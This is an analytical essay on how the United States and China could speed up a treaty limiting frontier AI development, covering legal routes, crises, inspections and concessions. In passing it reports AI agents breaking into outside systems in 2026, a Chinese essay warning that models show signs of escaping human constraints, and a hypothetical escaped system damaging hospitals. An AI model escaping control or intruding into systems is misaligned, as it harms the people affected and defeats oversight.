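Even at the pace of New START, an agreement proposed in January 2027 would take two years to reach its first inspections, and AI systems may be harder to restrain by then. Political acceleration means changes in priority, procedure or preparation that shorten the time governments need. Seven things would help: a shared view of the danger, an event that makes the danger urgent, leaders who commit themselves personally, a small first group of parties, a quick legal form, texts and inspectors prepared beforehand, and something to offer those who would lose from the agreement. By December 2026, the United States and China had several of these in part.

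### A danger both governments recognise

Negotiators who fear the same thing can start by discussing how to prevent it. If only one government is worried, the other is likely to see a proposed limit as an attempt to hold it back, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

Some of the strongest warnings of 2026 came from people who profit from AI development. On 28 July, staff of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatories and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately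 pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

By September, Amodei had gone further and announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also cut back development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

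In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump ruled out American support for international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*).

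Xi has sounded more cautious. At the September summit he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on the official line, so the essay probably makes the subject safer for them to discuss. But it doesn't commit the government to a limit, and because China is behind, it has an obvious interest in urging the leading country to be careful.

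Washington and Beijing could act without first agreeing on the chance of extinction. Analysts told ABC News that lesser dangers, such as terrorist attacks carried out with AI, also threaten both countries. Fear of terrorists gives the two governments a reason to keep dangerous models away from other people, but much less reason to stop building them. They would have to fear their own systems before they halted development.

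### What a crisis can do

An emergency can end years of waiting because it forces leaders to put one subject ahead of others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the American government, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that major change becomes likely when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. Such opportunities are short, so officials who have no proposal when one arises may not have time to develop one.

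In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their political effects depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to press for change. For example, Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed a law 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of March 1989.

A crisis can also start arguments about what it means. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009), in *Crisis Exploitation*, used 15 cases to examine how governments and their critics compete to define what went wrong and who is responsible. Most of this research concerns domestic policy. The competition could be worse between rival countries, because each government can blame the other.

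The kind of AI disaster therefore matters as much as its size. In an interview with VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. If an American company's system escaped and damaged American hospitals, the American government would have a reason to restrain its own industry. If the damage were to Chinese hospitals instead, the Chinese government might at first mistake the accident for an attack, and the crisis could set back talks. A working channel for the two governments to discuss incidents would make this less likely.

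The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, were too small to force a decision of this kind, but they did draw attention. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after the July disclosures but largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards.

Officials also have to understand an event before they can use it. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, warned that technical knowledge of advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies while the US government was trying to catch up. Such a government might miss a serious warning or learn of it weeks late.

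Planning for a treaty should start before a disaster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects that military AI mistakes will keep killing people until a catastrophic one makes everyone reconsider. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Liao urges governments to "do this homework before paying a terrible price". Kingdon's account supports that advice even if only a disaster will move governments, because someone has to write the proposal before the opportunity comes.

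### Commitment by two presidents

A head of government can settle arguments that ministries would otherwise continue for months. The American cabinet is divided over China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). An agreement on frontier AI would involve chips, intelligence and trade, so only Trump could overrule all the officials with a reason to object.

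In China, Xi's approval matters at least as much. He and Trump met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Frequent summits give officials deadlines, and leaders like to have something to announce at them.

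If Trump changed his mind about regulation, his past opposition could help him win support for a treaty. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue that hawkish presidents have to offer less to win support for arms control than presidents known for favouring cooperation. Trump, who says that "whoever wins with AI wins", would be hard to portray as careless about competition with China.

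Agreements between leaders are vulnerable when they depend on personal relations. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two men led them. Trump's term ends in January 2029, the month inspections would begin on the fast schedule. A new president would have to decide whether to admit the first Chinese inspectors.

### Which countries come first

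An agreement between the two leading countries has fewer positions to reconcile than a global one. If Moser and Rose's rule for trade talks held for all 193 members of the United Nations, their talks would conclude at about 5 percent of the rate of talks between two countries. This applies the rule far beyond the regional trade deals it came from, but talks among more countries probably do take longer.

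The UN already has a larger forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states could take part in its first session, held in Geneva in July 2026, and the second will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026). These meetings can spread knowledge and let smaller states be heard, but they are poorly suited to urgent negotiations because they happen only once a year.

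The 22 leaders who issued a call at the UN in September were a smaller group, but not the one needed. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

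Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the signatories did not include Britain, France, the United States or China. The signatories also set no thresholds. Their proposal could become useful if the United States and China wanted a neutral body to hold records or train inspectors, but the signatories can't make either government want one.

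Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects the American rejection of global governance to increase China's influence in international organisations, though the organisations may lose influence. He concludes that the hard problems of AI oversight need the direct involvement of both countries. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests Britain and Japan as partners for the United States if cooperation with China proves impossible. An agreement with them would be easier to reach and could establish common tests, but it would not reassure Americans who fear that China will carry on.

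### Four routes through Washington

Ratification is the stage governments can shorten most by choosing a different legal form. American law offers several:

| Route | Approval needed | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | New START, 2010 | 34 senators can block it |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Majority in both houses, often with 60 senators to end debate | Missile limits with the Soviet Union, 1972 | Either house can block it |
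| Executive agreement on the President's own authority | No vote | Settlement of the Iran hostage crisis, 1981 | Uncertain legal limits |
| Political commitment | No vote | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | No duty under international law |

The Senate's two-thirds rule is an obstacle. Senators approved New START by 71 votes to 26, only six more than it needed, more than eight months after the signing. To win support, President Obama promised about \$85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. But the rule does not always cause delay, and any of the routes can be quick when most politicians support a deal. In 1972 Richard Nixon submitted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Senate and sent a companion agreement on offensive missiles to both houses. The Senate approved the treaty about two months before the companion agreement cleared Congress, and the two took effect on the same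 day.

An executive agreement would avoid a vote, but it might not give Trump enough authority. Under a law first passed in 1961, a president can oblige the United States to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way only through a treaty or with the authority of Congress. It is unclear whether a cap on training in commercial data centres would count as such a limit, though opponents would certainly say that it did.

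Trump already has some power over the companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. This shows that the government can act within weeks when it has a legal tool. But export controls are designed to govern who gets access to a technology, and may not cover models that a company trains domestically for its own use.

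Congress could shorten the process by acting before the talks end. For trade agreements, it has at times set negotiating goals in advance and promised a prompt vote without amendments. It could do the same for frontier AI, or pass a law that lets the president enforce a limit as soon as China accepts an equivalent one. Some members already want stricter limits than Trump does. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027, according to VOA.

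Legal form causes less delay in Beijing. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies China's important treaties, usually meets every two months and is very unlikely to reject one that Xi supports. Chinese officials would worry more about how long an American promise would last. They saw the United States abandon the Iran deal three years after making it, and a successor could probably withdraw without Congress from any agreement that Trump could sign without Congress.

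The two governments could quickly sign an executive agreement that bound them for, say, two years, while the Senate considered a longer treaty. If the Senate rejected the treaty, they would at least have had two years of restraint. But a failed vote might also end the short agreement, because Beijing could take it as a sign that American support was running out.

### Work that can start before talks

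Governments can prepare a text and train inspectors without agreeing to use either. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* recommends bringing more scientists and engineers into unofficial talks, some of them with officials present, to identify technical problems. It recommends a leading role for American national laboratories, including the Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia. In unofficial talks, participants can explore a limit that their governments are not ready to propose.

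The incident channel could also serve as preparation if the governments take it seriously. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need domestic rules requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the threshold would be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital.

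Each of these steps would produce something a later treaty could use. Officials would have a shared definition of a serious incident, and engineers on both sides would know whom to call. Bessent also wanted to use the talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. If American and Chinese testers came to trust the same tests, negotiators could use the results to define which models a treaty covered, a task that could otherwise take up much of the negotiation.

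Preparation becomes more important as the other stages get shorter. Suppose one government proposes a limit to another in January 2027 and talks open a month later. The talks take three months, as the Washington naval conference did, and the agreement binds both countries on signature. Inspections start just under seven months later, the same gap as under the missile treaty of 1987. Inspectors would then be at work in about December 2027, roughly when Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher.

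This is close to the best that past practice allows, and nobody has achieved all of it at once. The diplomats in Washington did not have to negotiate inspections, and the inspectors for the 1987 treaty worked from a text that took years to write. Monitoring equipment that takes one or two years to prepare would not be ready, so the first checks would rely on people in the data centres. Without a draft text and a pool of trained inspectors, the same political commitment would produce a later or vaguer agreement.

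### What to offer the losers

Those who expect to lose from an agreement can delay it in every capital at once. A government can buy off some of them, and doing so before they organise a campaign will usually save time.

AI companies would lose future sales from a limit, but they would lose less if their competitors had to obey it too. Nolan's experts say that no company can credibly slow down alone without falling behind less cautious rivals. Applying the limit equally is therefore a valuable concession to these companies, and the government gives up little by making it. It doesn't help chip designers or investors, who don't mind which AI company wins and would prefer that all of them keep buying chips.

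China will want something as well, and access to chips is the obvious offer, but the US has been tightening that access. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The day after the meeting, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none.

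Access to American chips may also be losing its value in negotiations. Bessent said in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that Chinese companies have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced processor they can buy under licence, because they are trying to build their own supply. If he is right, the United States would gain more by offering access soon than by keeping the offer for a later negotiation.

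Trade concessions are easier to exchange. At their earlier summits the two governments agreed on better tariff terms for \$30 billion of goods in each direction and extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was simpler than AI or chips, and that visible results there could build trust. Concessions on soybeans might help a leader who already wants an agreement win support for it at home, but they won't persuade a government to give up a technology it regards as decisive.

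### What the autumn summits produced

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue just before the September summit, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the summit, the two countries named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

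Before travelling to Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks there should prevent misunderstandings, set up direct alerts about serious incidents, and cover testing and human control. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The public results on AI were two American statements and some general language from China.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the US and Chinese presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has said how the understanding would work, how anyone would monitor it, or which operations it covers. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control, but no limits on military systems. It also cites a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Joe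 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

In the second statement, made the same day, Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ calls this a new move for a president who has insisted that regulation would help China. Trump gave no details or date. It is also unclear whether the incident channel works yet.

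Days earlier in Shenzhen, Trump had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if he mainly objects to international bodies, such as the one the 22 leaders proposed, and would accept rules that he and Xi made themselves. But "anything to control" the technology would seem to include a limit on training, and nobody outside the talks can say which position he will keep.

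It is therefore unclear whether the period between a first serious proposal and an agreement has begun. "Joint guardrails" could become the first serious proposal for a limit, or the phrase could just be another name for the incident channel.

### The limit of the relationship or a first step

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He told a panel, in remarks reported by VOA, that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Each country can therefore still hope to win. Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

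The wider relationship gives sceptics more reason for doubt. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), an analysis of the May summit, found few major new deals and expected future meetings to manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the détente. A dispute over Taiwan could also end it at any time.

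Other experts expect the same small results but value them more highly. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic first goal was simply to discuss how each country sees the risks. Sisson thought that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for others. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published an assessment that the May summit had brought AI into a more practical bilateral discussion and that the long-term prospects were promising. McGuire himself accepts that dialogue can build confidence and help both governments understand the danger.

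History offers some support for small steps. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty five weeks later. Both probably came from the same fear of war, though, so the hotline may not have caused the treaty. The understanding that Biden and Xi reached in 2024 is less encouraging because, two years later, the broader understanding it led to remains unwritten.

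Small steps prepare for larger ones when officials have to build something to carry them out. A reporting law, an agreed threshold and a staffed office would still be useful after the presidents had left office. A friendly statement about human control can help leaders begin, but it saves later negotiators very little work. The incident channel will be a good test, because it needs all three to do more than let the two sides call each other. Triolo adds that whether it survived a crisis would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

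McGuire's judgement is the better guide to the next few months, since neither government has moved towards inspections. It is less reliable for a year or two ahead, because any judgement about what relations between the two governments would allow depends on their leaders seeing the danger roughly as they do now. A shock or a rapid advance in AI could change the leaders' view faster than it changed anything else.

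### Objections to haste

Speed has drawbacks even for people who want a treaty, the most familiar being weak verification. Diplomats under pressure leave out the most contentious clauses, which are often those on verification. Such an omission can last for decades, as it has in the Biological Weapons Convention. Two leaders who want an announcement may accept an even vaguer text. Governments would then relax, although a cheater could continue the restricted work.

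Supporters can reply that a quick agreement could be temporary. It could cover only what inspectors can already check, such as the number of chips in known data centres, and expire after two years unless the parties had added stronger checks. The end date would put pressure on negotiators to finish the work, so this is a good answer as long as both governments fear letting the agreement expire.

Emergency limits could also concentrate power. At the UN in September, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained that a handful of technology companies were running "a race with no ethical boundaries", and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted countries to build their own capacity to audit AI models. A freeze on training could leave those companies with the best permitted models and no new competitors. It could also put two governments' inspectors in every major data centre,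 giving those governments detailed knowledge that nobody else had.

The alternative may concentrate power further, because whoever reached superintelligence first could gain a greater advantage than any inspector would have. A limit that binds both governments and companies, with independent evaluators and a fixed term, would reduce the danger. This reply does not justify an agreement that stops companies but lets the two governments continue in secret, and outsiders would have good reason to oppose such an agreement, however quickly it arrived.

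Trump's own objection is that rules would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". Delay does have a price, since better AI could bring better medicines and higher incomes. If each year of delay costs $B$, a delay of $D$ years is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of catastrophe by an amount $\Delta p$ such that

$$\Delta p\,L > D\,B$$

where $L$ is the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of a century of those benefits. A two-year delay then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. Someone who thinks the whole danger is smaller than that should reject the delay, while someone who puts it at 10 percent should accept a delay that removes a quarter of it. The sum leaves out the value of the lives lost, which would favour caution, and the chance that a limit proves hard to lift, which would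 count against it.

Countries outside the first group have a different complaint, which is that two governments would decide how fast everyone's technology could advance and the rest would have little say. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned the General Assembly that AI could deepen inequality if countries did not prepare for it. A limit written by the two governments might worsen that inequality, especially if it froze the existing ranking of countries.

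Countries left out of the first negotiations are usually told that they can join later and shape the permanent treaty. They would have more reason to believe this if the first text included promises of seats in the new organisation and access to permitted models. The 22 leaders have already called for trusted evaluation and scientific expertise in all regions. But consultation takes time, and a government that thinks it has only a year will probably consult the countries that make chips and inform most of the others afterwards.

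AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to this approach because, its director Matthias Spielkamp argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed. He says the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European rules and laws against computer intrusion, and that executives facing prison or fines in the billions would soon change their behaviour.

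He is right that governments don't need to wait for a treaty to punish a company whose agents break into someone else's systems. But domestic enforcement can't bind foreign competitors, and a company may obey every existing law while training a system nobody can control. Rules requiring companies to report serious incidents would help with both approaches. They would give prosecutors evidence, and Triolo thinks the United States and China must have them before their channel can function.
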